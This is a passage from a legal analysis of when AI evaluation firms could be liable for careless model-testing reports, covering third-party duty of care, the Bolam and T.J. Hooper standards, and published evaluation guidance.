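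Investors may also have a claim under statute. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 covers accountants, engineers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". If such an expert agrees to be named as having prepared part of a share-offering document, buyers can sue the expert over misleading statements or omissions in that part. The expert has a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. An AI developer might include an outside evaluation in such a document. Lawyers could argue about whether evaluators have a "profession" in this sense, but an evaluator can avoid the risk by refusing consent to be named.

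### People who suffer physical harm

Courts worry less about unlimited liability when someone is physically hurt. Suppose the firm tests a medical AI assistant and carelessly reports that it never recommends a dangerous dose. A hospital relies on the report, a nurse follows the assistant's advice, and a patient who has never heard of the firm is poisoned.

Section 311 of the *Restatement* covers careless false information that leads to physical harm. For the firm to be liable, the hospital must have acted in reasonable reliance on the report, and the firm should have expected that action to endanger people like the patient. The section can apply even if the patient never read the report and the firm didn't know which hospital would use it.

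Section 324A applies to services instead of statements. It covers someone who undertakes work for another, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the work is necessary to protect third parties. A third party injured by careless work can recover if the carelessness increased the risk, if the defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third party, or if someone relied on the work. An evaluator could argue that it didn't increase the risk, because the model would have been just as dangerous without any test. But if the hospital dropped its own checks because of the report, the patient can argue that the hospital relied on the evaluator's work. And if the developer handed over all its safety testing to the evaluator, the patient can argue that the evaluator had taken over the developer's duty.

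American courts have applied similar reasoning to product certifiers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that *Good Housekeeping* magazine had endorsed with its seal. A California appeal court let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although she had bought the shoes from a shop. It rejected her claim that the publisher was liable without proof of carelessness. The court also thought that the seal covered only the shoes' general design and materials, not every individual pair. This limit would protect an AI evaluator less, because a fault in a model is usually present in every copy.

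In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), an exploding fire extinguisher injured a worker. A federal court in Delaware let him pursue a claim against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design. In both cases the court only allowed the claim to go forward and did not find that the certifier had been careless.

The distinction between financial and physical harm could matter a lot for AI. A report that wrongly finds no risk of a model helping to make a pathogen could lead to deaths, so sections 311 and 324A would be relevant. A report that wrongly finds no risk of hacking would more often lead to stolen money and lost business, so the stricter rules for financial harm would apply. In the running example, where the model breaks into the supplier's network, the hospital group's loss is financial.

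### The PIP breast-implant litigation

The largest dispute over a certifier's duty to strangers concerns silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Under EU law, PIP needed approval from a *notified body*, an organisation, often private, that a government has authorised to check products. It hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system and examine the implants' design file. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, TÜV first approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times without finding a breach. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that TÜV maintained its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to test the implants themselves.

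From late 2002, PIP filled many implants with unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP switched to the approved gel before each one and hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and a court later convicted its managers. An estimated 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. PIP could not pay them, so many sought compensation from TÜV.

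Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. German judges referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps if evidence suggests that a product may break the rules. The court also held that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the products, but left it to national law to decide whether those people can sue.

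Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, because nobody had established any warning signs that should have made TÜV do more. The ruling, *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), concerned how far a notified body must check products. The court didn't need to decide whether TÜV owed her a duty at all.

A health insurer sued TÜV for €50,287.15 for repeat operations on 26 women. The lower courts dismissed the claim on the ground that TÜV owed patients no duty. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) agreed that the women couldn't rely on TÜV's contract with PIP, because PIP had signed it to get access to the market, not to protect patients. But German law also makes people liable if they break a statute designed to protect others, and the court held that the rules on notified bodies were such a statute. It sent the case back to a court in Nuremberg without deciding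 whether TÜV had broken them.

French courts reached conflicting decisions on TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) ruled against TÜV in another suit, the first French appeal court to do so. The Paris appeal court also ruled against TÜV in May. TÜV's lawyer replied that the Paris ruling contradicted the EU court and a recent decision from Versailles, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable* (2021).

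PIP's purchasing records were decisive in the Aix case. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. It had removed the industrial gel from its purchasing database but hadn't invented any purchases of approved gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, but TÜV argued that comparing gel orders with production was complex and that it had no duty to do so without a warning sign. The judges treated the mismatch itself as the warning sign, and found that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud.

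The Cour de cassation upheld this finding of fault in May 2023 but quashed the ruling on damages. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants going back to April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and, by the court's own account, the audit that should have caught the problem took place in November 2004. The case went to Lyon for a decision on the remaining issues. In other proceedings earlier that year, the Aix court had ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers, cited in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

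French and German courts reached different results partly because their laws differ. Article 1240 of the French civil code makes people liable for harm that their fault causes, and the victim doesn't have to show separately that they were owed a duty. German law requires a more specific basis for liability, such as a contract or a protective statute. The facts also differed. The French judges relied on a gap in the purchasing records, while Schmitt lost because her case contained no established warning sign. Since 2020, the two countries' laws have been closer than the early results suggest.

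The EU's AI Act also has notified bodies check some high-risk systems, so a body that approved one carelessly might face similar claims. Most AI evaluators aren't notified bodies. In a claim against one that isn't, a German court would have to find another protective statute, but a French court could still start from Article 1240.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A contracted evaluator clearly owes a duty to the developer. Whether it owes one to other readers depends heavily on what the developer told it about how the report would be used. A firm that knows the developer needs the report to win a contract with one hospital group is in much the same position as the bean weigher. One that knows only that a summary will appear in a system card is closer to the auditor doing a routine annual audit. The written terms of the engagement may therefore matter as much as the report.

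Someone who publishes a free academic benchmark faces much less legal risk. They usually haven't tested the model in question and may not know it exists, so they have made no statement about it. The nearest authority is *Waters v. Autuori*, a 1996 Connecticut decision that Feinman cites. It held that the body that writes US auditing standards owed third parties no duty when it issued them. Working for free isn't a complete defence, because section 324A also covers unpaid services, but an injured person would still have to show that the benchmark's author had undertaken to protect someone. The risk could rise if the author also runs models on the benchmark and tells hospitals which ones are safe.

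Government institutes have further protection in the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to a couple who had overpaid for a house after relying on a careless government appraisal. A company that bought a model because of a careless federal evaluation would probably face the same obstacle. The Act also excludes claims based on many policy choices, which could include deciding what to test.

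In the United Kingdom, people can generally sue the government in negligence, so a court would ask the questions from *Caparo*. A business would struggle to show that a government institute intended its findings to guide the business's purchase, especially if the institute had given them only to ministers and the developer.

### Disclaimers, opinion and free speech

The bank in *Hedley Byrne* escaped liability with a disclaimer, and evaluators could try the same. But in the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and other exclusions must be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valuing an ordinary house for a lender missed a serious defect. The House of Lords held him liable to the buyer despite his disclaimer, partly because buyers of modest homes commonly relied on such surveys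 and rarely paid for their own.

Stating a specific limit is likely to protect an evaluator better than a general disclaimer. If the firm writes, "We made one attempt on each network, so these results don't show what a persistent attacker could do," the hospital group has been told what it can't safely infer. If it draws that inference anyway, its reliance looks unreasonable. The limit helps less against a claim by a poisoned patient, who never saw the report, but it could still show that the hospital shouldn't have relied on the firm for that purpose.

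An evaluator can't always defend itself by arguing that "the model is safe to release" is only an opinion. In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court explained that the law can treat an opinion as a statement of fact if the speaker claims special expertise and the listener reasonably relies on it. The court had no doubt that audit opinions qualified. It would probably treat a firm conclusion from an evaluator that describes itself as an expert the same way.

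The US Constitution's protection of free speech gives evaluators a better argument, at least for published work. Credit rating agencies have used it for years. In *Compuware v. Moody's* (2007), a federal appeals court rejected a company's suit over its published rating because the company couldn't show that Moody's knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. But in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal court in New York refused this protection for ratings that agencies gave only to a select group of investors. By analogy, a public benchmark or leaderboard would have more protection than a confidential report for one buyer.

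EU law treats rating agencies less generously, making them civilly liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct (Langenbucher 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*). That rule doesn't cover AI evaluators.

### From the report to the harm

Causation may be hard to prove even when the evaluator owed a duty and wrote a careless report. The investors in *Bily*, who included corporate insiders and venture capitalists hoping to make a large profit within months, claimed that they had relied on the audit. The California Supreme Court doubted that they would have decided not to invest if the accounts had shown a $3 million loss on sales of $68 million.

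An AI claim could fail for similar reasons. Suppose the testing firm had reported its 13 successes in 20 networks. The developer might have released the model anyway, perhaps with an extra filter, because a competitor had just released something similar. If the developer already knew about the successes from its own tests, the firm's report would have made little difference. A claim about misuse could also fail because the attacker might have done the same damage with a different model.

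A written release rule would make the first step easier to prove. If the developer had promised to hold back any model that succeeded at least 18% of the time, a careful report of 13 successes in 20 would have required it to hold the model back. The developer could have broken its promise, but the promise would give a court better evidence than guesses about what executives might have done. Developers' safety policies could therefore increase evaluators' risk of liability, even though evaluators didn't write them.

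Evaluators may also blame the criminal who misused the model. The Mississippi Supreme Court accepted a version of this defence in *Touche Ross v. Commercial Union* (1987), clearing an auditor because the loss resulted from crimes committed after the audit. But an evaluator hired to find out whether criminals could use a model to break into networks can't easily claim that such a break-in was outside the scope of its work. The defence should work better for a firm that tested only whether the model gave accurate medical advice.

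## Which test of careful work would apply to evaluators

If an evaluator owed the claimant a duty of care, the court must then decide whether the evaluator was careful enough. Legal systems differ over how much weight to give the views and practices of other evaluators. In England and New South Wales, a professional can usually win by showing that enough competent colleagues accept what they did. In an ordinary American negligence case, common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, and a court can find a whole trade careless.

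To see the difference, suppose the testing firm in the running example ran only one test, with one harness and one attempt on each of the 20 simulated networks, and no attempt succeeded. In its report, the firm describes this setup accurately and concludes that the model cannot carry out network intrusions unaided. When the hospital group asks why the firm didn't try harder, the firm replies that most laboratories report a single elicitation setup. Assume for this example that the reply is true.

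### Deference to peers in England and New South Wales

The peer-opinion test is named after *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a 1957 case in the Queen's Bench Division. John Bolam, a salesman with depression, had electroconvulsive therapy in August 1954. The doctor gave him no relaxant drug and had nurses do little to hold him still, and the convulsions dislocated both his hips and fractured his pelvis. Relaxants would have almost eliminated the risk of fracture but carried a small risk of death. Competent doctors disagreed about which risk to take, and one witness had seen only one such fracture in 50,000 cases.

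Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body" of doctors skilled in that work. This held even if other doctors disagreed, and the jury didn't have to decide which practice was better. But a doctor couldn't stubbornly keep using a technique that practically all informed colleagues had rejected. The jury had to judge the treatment by what doctors knew in 1954, not what they learned later, and it found for the hospital.

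The *Bolam* test applies beyond medicine. The case note *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, which isurv publishes for surveyors, describes it as widely accepted for professional negligence in all fields. McNair, the judge in *Bolam*, applied it to anyone who claims a special skill and did not mention licences, so an English court could probably apply it to an evaluator.

Critics thought courts had let doctors set their own standard. *The Rise of "The Bolam Test"* (1995) called on judges to reassert control over what doctors owe their patients. The House of Lords partly did so two years later in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup and twice had difficulty breathing. The nurses called a doctor, who didn't come, and Patrick later suffered brain damage. The doctor said she wouldn't have put a tube down his airway even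 if she had come, so the court had to decide whether that choice would have been negligent.

According to isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords held that a professional can be liable despite supportive expert opinion if the judge isn't satisfied that the opinion is reasonable or responsible. A case summary from Hong Kong's PolyU adds that the opinion must withstand logical analysis, but that judges will rarely find that it doesn't. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* explains that the Lords found the defence experts' opinion in Bolitho logical and the claim failed. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) read the decision as reaffirming the older Bolam test.

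New South Wales has put a version of the peer-opinion test into statute. Under section 5O of its Civil Liability Act 2002, a professional isn't liable in negligence for a professional service if they prove that peers in Australia widely accepted their conduct as competent practice at the time. Acceptance needn't be universal, and two conflicting opinions can both qualify. The court can disregard an opinion only if it considers the opinion irrational. Because acceptance must be wide, a small but respectable group of peers that might be enough in England might be too few in New South Wales.

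Section 5P of the same Act removes this defence for warnings, advice and other information about the risk of death or injury associated with a professional service. An evaluation report is largely information about risk, so a claimant might argue that the defence doesn't cover it. The evaluator could answer that the risk comes from the model, not from the evaluator's service.

### Ordinary reasonableness in the United States

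The leading American case on common practice is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Hurwitz and Lu recount it in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026). Tugboats without radio receivers missed a storm warning at a time when only some crews carried them. The owners had followed a common practice, but Judge Learned Hand still found them negligent. He accepted that sensible precautions are usually common. But he wrote that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

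If a court doesn't defer to the trade, it can decide what was reasonable by using the test Judge Learned Hand suggested in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Judges treat this as a guide and rarely have exact figures, but an evaluator might have them.

Suppose a reasonable evaluator would have thought, before testing, that there was a 20% chance the model could break into each network on 10% of attempts, and an 80% chance it couldn't break in at all. If the model has the ability, 20 attempts will all fail about 12% of the time. Stopping at 20 leads to a wrong all-clear about 2.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.12). With ten attempts on each network, or 200 in all, the chance of missing the ability falls below one in a billion.

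If a wrong all-clear costs customers $2 million on average, the expected loss is about $49,000. The remaining 180 attempts would cost $18,000 at $100 each, so a reasonable firm would run them. But if the firm had good reason to think there was a 5% chance that the model had the ability, the expected loss would be only about $12,000, and the firm could defend stopping at 20.

American law traditionally judges some professions, such as medicine, by what Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, calls the customary care standard. Juries may ask only whether the professional departed from customary practice, not whether the custom itself was reasonable. A minority school of thought can count as customary. Choi also cites research from 2000 that found courts gradually moving away from this deference to custom.

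### The same report under each test

These tests could produce different results for the testing firm:

| Test | What the court decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* (England) | Does a responsible body of evaluators accept this practice as proper? | The firm wins if credible evaluators defend it, even if others object |
| *Bolam* as limited by *Bolitho* (England) | Does their opinion also withstand logical analysis? | Depends on what the report concluded from the test |
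| Section 5O (New South Wales) | Did Australian peers widely accept the practice, and is their opinion rational? | The firm wins if it can prove wide acceptance, which could be hard in a small field |
| *The T.J. Hooper* (United States) | Would a reasonable evaluator have done more? | The firm probably loses if more attempts were cheap and the danger was serious |
| Customary care (United States) | Did the firm depart from professional custom? | The firm probably wins, if evaluators count as professionals |

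Even under *Bolam*, showing that most laboratories report one setup isn't enough, because peers must accept the practice as proper. Outside evaluators might all run one setup because they have no time for another, and readily admit that it's a poor way to rule out a danger. The firm would need peers to testify that the practice is sound, not just a survey showing that it's common.

The firm would also need peer support for its conclusion, not just its testing method. There are good reasons to use one fixed harness when comparing models, as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness. But the firm concluded that the model cannot carry out intrusions, and a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would still fail all 20 attempts about one time in eight. An expert defending the conclusion would have to explain why that chance was acceptable. If the expert couldn't, this might be one of the rare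 cases in which an English judge rejects the expert's opinion. The firm would have a much better defence under every test of careful work if it had reported only "no successes in 20 single attempts".

The *Hooper* test gives a different result mainly because the court itself weighs cost against danger. In England, the judge asks whether the experts weighed them defensibly, and two experts can both do so yet reach opposite answers. The difference between the tests matters most in close cases. If 180 more attempts would have cost almost nothing and could have prevented a disaster, the firm might lose in both countries.

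### Whether evaluation is a profession

An American evaluator would benefit from the customary care standard only if a court treated evaluation as a profession. According to Choi, a degree, a licence or a code of ethics is neither necessary nor sufficient. He proposes that courts look for three features in the work:

1. Practitioners must use a lot of judgement, because the science is uncertain.
2. Serious bad outcomes happen even when practitioners are competent.
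3. Society needs the service anyway.

Choi reasons that juries too easily blame a doctor whose patient has died, even though some patients will die under any doctor, but that full immunity would protect incompetent doctors. The customary care standard is a compromise that still lets courts punish doctors who fall below what their colleagues accept. In earlier work, Choi argued that software developers meet all three conditions, because software can fail at any point, nobody can test every path through a large program, and society depends on software.

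Choi is less sure about the people who build AI models. They write relatively little code and usually choose from a limited range of settings, so experts might eventually agree on a baseline. He also considers AI testing more orderly than software testing, because a developer can test a model on data held back from training and measure its accuracy with established statistics. If experts can agree on how to do the work, courts can apply ordinary reasonableness. Choi still sees a strong case that the theory is too immature for this today.

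His larger doubt is whether society needs AI services. He compares AI to aviation in the early twentieth century, when American law treated flying as an exceptionally dangerous activity and made operators pay for crashes even without proof that they had been careless. He favours a similar rule for AI for now, but expects courts to move away from it as AI becomes part of ordinary life.

Choi wrote about people who build models, but his conditions seem to fit evaluators better. Evaluators need a lot of judgement to choose which threats to test, what tools to provide and when to stop. Choi's account of orderly testing fits an image classifier, but it fits an open-ended hacking test much less well, and he notes that generated outputs are much harder to check. Competent evaluators will also sometimes be wrong. In the earlier example of a model just above a release threshold, an honest test of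 400 attempts wrongly cleared the model about one time in six. Society may also need careful evaluation even if it could do without AI, because people have more reason to test a technology when it is dangerous.

The aviation rule fits evaluators worse. Choi justifies it by arguing that whoever creates a risk should pay for the harm, but an evaluator usually doesn't create the model's dangers. Making evaluators pay whenever they wrongly report that a model is safe, however careful they were, could drive many of them out of the field.

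Hurwitz and Lu take a more traditional view of professions than Choi. They observe that the professional standard mostly applies to people in self-regulating occupations, where a licensing body can also discipline them. Their difficult case is sales representatives who advise surgeons during operations on how to use a medical device. The representatives may know the device better than the surgeon, but they have no medical licence, and courts have had to ask which standard applies to them. Evaluators are in a similar position because they have specialised knowledge that a jury would struggle to assess, but no professional body licenses or disciplines them.

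Choi notes that professionals can't use a contract to waive malpractice claims. Evaluators who gained professional status, and with it the protection of custom, might therefore lose some of the contractual protection they have now.

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma argued in 2025 that society should create an AI profession instead of waiting for courts to recognise one. She would require engineers who build commercial AI products to get a licence, complete standard training and follow mandatory technical and ethical guidelines. Professional tribunals could discipline them, and the worst offenders could lose their livelihood. She thinks changing the standard of care alone would do little to change how engineers work. She reads Choi as doubting that a professional standard suits AI engineers because their field is young and lacks consensus, and replies that these are reasons to build institutions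 that can produce one. This partly misreads Choi, who counts a lack of consensus in favour of deferring to custom. He has doubts because experts may agree on a baseline and because AI is not yet an essential service.

She points to the hundreds of AI tools that developers made during the COVID-19 pandemic, some of which they built, tested and deployed within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for patients. This is good evidence that carelessly tested tools can reach the public, but weaker evidence for licensing, since hospitals staffed by licensed doctors presumably used some of them.

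Sharma's proposal concerns engineers, but part of her argument applies directly to evaluators. She notes that even harsh critics of professional licensing accept it for services that need great expertise, affect the wider public and are hard for customers to judge. Evaluation meets the last condition, since a customer such as a hospital group needs an evaluator largely because it cannot judge an evaluation for itself.

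### Peers who depend on developers

Sharma hopes a profession would help its members resist their employers. But under a peer-based test, evaluators who depend on developers for fees and access could end up setting a low standard for everyone, even without conspiring to. If developers usually allow a week for testing, evaluators will get used to running one setup. After a few years they may sincerely regard this as good practice, and experts will say so in court.

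Choi acknowledges that members of a profession may protect each other through a "conspiracy of silence". He also asks why courts should trust AI developers to govern themselves when many of the field's leaders say self-governance can't work.

One reply is that courts can reject an unreasonable custom. This reply is strong in an ordinary American negligence case, where *The T.J. Hooper* lets the court decide what care required. It is weaker in England, where judges may reject peer opinion, but the House of Lords expected them to do so rarely and didn't do so in *Bolitho* itself. It fails under a strict American customary care standard, because the jury isn't allowed to find the custom unreasonable.

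English-style courts sometimes find a common professional practice negligent. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), an appeal from Hong Kong, a lender's solicitors handed the money to the other side's solicitor in return for a promise to deliver the documents later, and that solicitor disappeared with it. Nearly all solicitors in Hong Kong completed such deals this way, but the Privy Council in London found the lender's solicitors negligent because the risk was obvious and they could have guarded against it. A hospital group could make a similar argument about a test that stopped after 20 attempts, but it would need an expert to show the judge that the risk was obvious.

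Evaluators with fewer ties to developers, such as METR, could provide that evidence. Their reasons for disagreeing with common practice could help a judge decide whether the other experts' opinion was logical, though the disagreement itself wouldn't prove negligence under *Bolam*. The claimant could also cast doubt on whether that opinion was responsible by showing that evaluators adopted the practice because developers wouldn't give them time for anything better.

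Courts can also change a custom by rewarding better evidence. Hurwitz and Lu describe how cautious many doctors were about X-rays at first. American courts began accepting X-ray photographs as evidence in the late 1890s, and surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, partly to protect themselves if a patient sued. If a court criticised a report for relying on a single setup, evaluators might respond in a similar way, since they could easily keep records of additional runs.

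### Expert witnesses and written standards

Most judges and jurors can't tell whether 20 attempts were enough, so expert witnesses would be central to any claim. The test determines what an expert has to prove. In England, the firm's expert can win the case by showing that responsible evaluators accept the practice and have logical reasons for it. In an ordinary American case, the same testimony helps the jury decide what was reasonable, but the jury can accept it and still find the firm careless.

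A new field may have few or no people who qualify as experts. According to the ALRC, Australia's law reform commission, some courts decide whether a developing subject counts as expertise by looking for general acceptance among specialists, while South Australian courts have asked whether the knowledge is organised or recognised enough to be reliable. In many US states, a malpractice claimant also needs a member of the profession to certify that the claim has merit. If evaluation became a profession, a claimant might have to find that person among a few hundred people who all hope to work with the same developers.

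Written standards can support an expert's opinion, but they rarely settle the case. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American decisions on technology and found that following a standard almost never proves care, and that breaking one is rarely enough to prove carelessness. (They disclose that they researched and drafted the article with ChatGPT.) Courts consider whether the standard was meant for this kind of defendant and risk, and when it was published. A standard published after the test can't show what evaluators expected at the time, though a court might accept it as evidence that a better test was possible.

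The expert has to apply the standard as well as cite it. In *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018), a federal court in Kentucky excluded an expert's opinion on product warnings because the expert had referred to a safety standard without applying it. An expert for the hospital group who cites guidance recommending several setups should therefore also apply it to the firm's work, for example by explaining how easily 20 attempts can miss a real ability and showing that the firm had the time and money to make more.

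Courts may give a new standard little weight even if it is relevant. Hurwitz and Lu argue that courts value custom because it reflects what a trade has learned from long experience, which the AI industry hasn't had time to accumulate. They call benchmarks, test harnesses and system cards "quasi-standards", and expect courts to trust them less than mature engineering standards. This weakens both the testing firm's appeal to common practice and a claimant's appeal to recent guidance.

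An evaluator's own written procedures may be the most specific standard a court has. If the testing firm's manual required ten attempts per network and the staff made only one because the deadline was close, the hospital group could use the manual as evidence of carelessness. The firm could try to justify the change, but it would be hard to argue that no reasonable evaluator would have made more.

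## What written guidance asks of evaluators and their reports

No law or professional code sets rules for how AI evaluators in general must test a model or what they must put in a report. But several organisations have published guidance, and a court deciding what a reasonable evaluator does would probably consult it first. An expert for the hospital group could cite the guidance against the testing firm, and the firm's expert could point to everything it doesn't specify.

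### Who wrote the guidance and whom it binds

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the guidance with the widest official backing, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. *Best Practice* is meant for outside evaluators, especially new ones, who run existing tests scored by software.

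The guidance has a narrow scope. It excludes tests of agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), attacks on safeguards, and the interpretation of results. The testing firm's break-in test is a test of an agent, so the guidance doesn't formally cover it, although the authors note that many of their practices apply to agents too. The guidance also doesn't cover the firm's worst mistake, drawing too broad a conclusion from 20 failures, because that was a mistake of interpretation.

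The International Network built on AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It doesn't appear to have published a final version by early October. The practices are voluntary, and NIST asked commenters which were emerging and which were existing best practices, so it evidently didn't regard them all as settled. In February, NIST (2026) described the outcome of the International Network's talks in San Diego as a "preliminary consensus".

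Two more documents come from the companies whose models evaluators test. OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026 as a set of recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what members of that industry body, all AI developers, do or are considering. The Forum stated in August 2025 that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". That statement would help an evaluator defend a test from that summer, but would be less useful for a test from late 2026.

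Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, planned to release a standard at its launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. SecureBio, the biosafety nonprofit, helped write the forum's AEF-1 standard and has adopted it. It has published how it meets the standard under each main heading, though some of the details may be SecureBio's own practices rather than requirements of the standard.

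Finally, the designers of *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the checklist for developers' reports, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

None of these documents has the force of law for evaluators. A contract could make one binding, and an evaluator that publicly adopts AEF-1 has made a promise, which a court could use in much the same way as the testing firm's own manual. The closest thing to a legal requirement is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to developers. They can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result follows from the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (the result is much the same when someone repeats the test).

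| Guidance | Author and status | Version, harness and elicitation | Uncertainty, negative results and limitations | Conflicts of interest and control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network, July 2026 | Ten members; voluntary, for outside evaluators | Record the version, provider and settings; log every setup tried | Report uncertainty; keep records of discarded setups; state what the test excludes | Nothing on either |
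| NIST AI 800-2, January 2026 draft | US agency; voluntary | Covers elicitation and the setup of agent tests | Report standard errors or confidence intervals; qualify claims | Neither is among its three main topics: objectives, testing and reporting |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Developer; recommendations | State the model, tools, harness, safeguards and budget; match the harness to the claim | Describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound; explain disqualified successes; no express call for error bars | Nothing on either; allows exceptions for confidentiality |
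| Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | Industry body; describes members' practice | Anyone repeating a test may need a near-identical model and the full procedure; no rule on harnesses | Be open about limitations and uncertainty; look for selective use of data | Asks for independent judgement; nothing on disclosing funding or approving publication |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Independent evaluators; a commitment for those who adopt it | Disclose the version, harness, tools and settings; say if access was insufficient | Disclose which tests the evaluator ran and what it found | Disclose funding; no payment that depends on results; developers can't remove unfavourable findings |
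| *STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025 | Researchers; voluntary, for developers' reports | Describe the version and the elicitation | Report confidence intervals | Concerns the tests, not who pays or approves |

### What most of the guidance has in common

Nearly all of these organisations want evaluators to identify the system they tested. The International Network asks them to record the model's version, the company serving it, the settings and the version of the test code, and to keep full logs. It also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. This advice could change the outcome of a negligence claim. In the earlier example of an honest error, the firm had no way to notice that a weaker model had been swapped in on the developer's servers. But if a quick comparison with published scores would have revealed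 the swap, and reasonable evaluators make that comparison, the same error could seem careless.

If an evaluator investigates only the scores that differ from the developer's, it will find mistakes only in those, which will bias its results towards the developer's.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, written for people who build tests of agents, has stricter wording. Builders must supply evidence that a person or a leading model can complete at least one of the tasks, and they should check the logs by hand for tool failures. The firm whose blocked network scanner made every attack fail would have found the fault this way.

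Evaluators should also explain how much effort they put into testing the model. OpenAI distinguishes between claims about what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models and how well its safeguards resist attack. To find a model's best performance, evaluators need the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably put together. To compare models, they need to give each one the same tasks, scoring and budget. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If the model in the running example succeeds in 10% of attempts and each attempt costs $100, a break-in costs about $1,000 on average. Readers who might dismiss a 10% success rate would probably take that cost more seriously.

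The International Network wants reports to include standard errors or a similar measure, and the NIST draft includes the same recommendation, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. But evaluators can follow this advice and still publish very different error bars for the same results. Suppose the testing firm makes ten attempts on each of its 20 simulated networks, and the model gets into half of the networks every time and never gets into the others. Its 50% success rate has almost no uncertainty for those 20 networks, because a repeat would give the same result. As an estimate for similar networks in general, it depends on a sample of only 20. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. An evaluator who treated all 200 attempts as independent would wrongly report a range of 43% to 57%.

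NIST's separate statistical guidance, AI 800-3, makes this distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The hospital group needs the second kind of estimate because its supplier's network wasn't among the 20.

Most of the guidance also tells evaluators to state their limitations and claim no more than their evidence supports. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among common flaws in safety reasoning, and this describes the testing firm's conclusion well. The Forum was advising outsiders who review a developer's argument, so the firm could reply that the advice wasn't about evaluators running their own tests. But it would struggle to explain why the reasoning was any better in its case.

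### Where the guidance conflicts

The International Network wants evaluators to score every model the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings when looking for a model's best performance. OpenAI broadly agrees. It also asks evaluators to test its models at least once with Codex, its coding tool, which makes sense because many customers will use the models that way. But OpenAI also suggests using Codex's open-source version as a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. This is harder to accept, because one company's harness may not get the best performance from a competitor's model.

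Developers and evaluators also differ over access. The Frontier Model Forum would give outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary". SecureBio asks for versions of models without safety filters or safety training, to see what a model could do if someone bypassed these safeguards. If SecureBio thinks its access was insufficient, it tells readers, which makes it harder for anyone to claim later that the report misled them.

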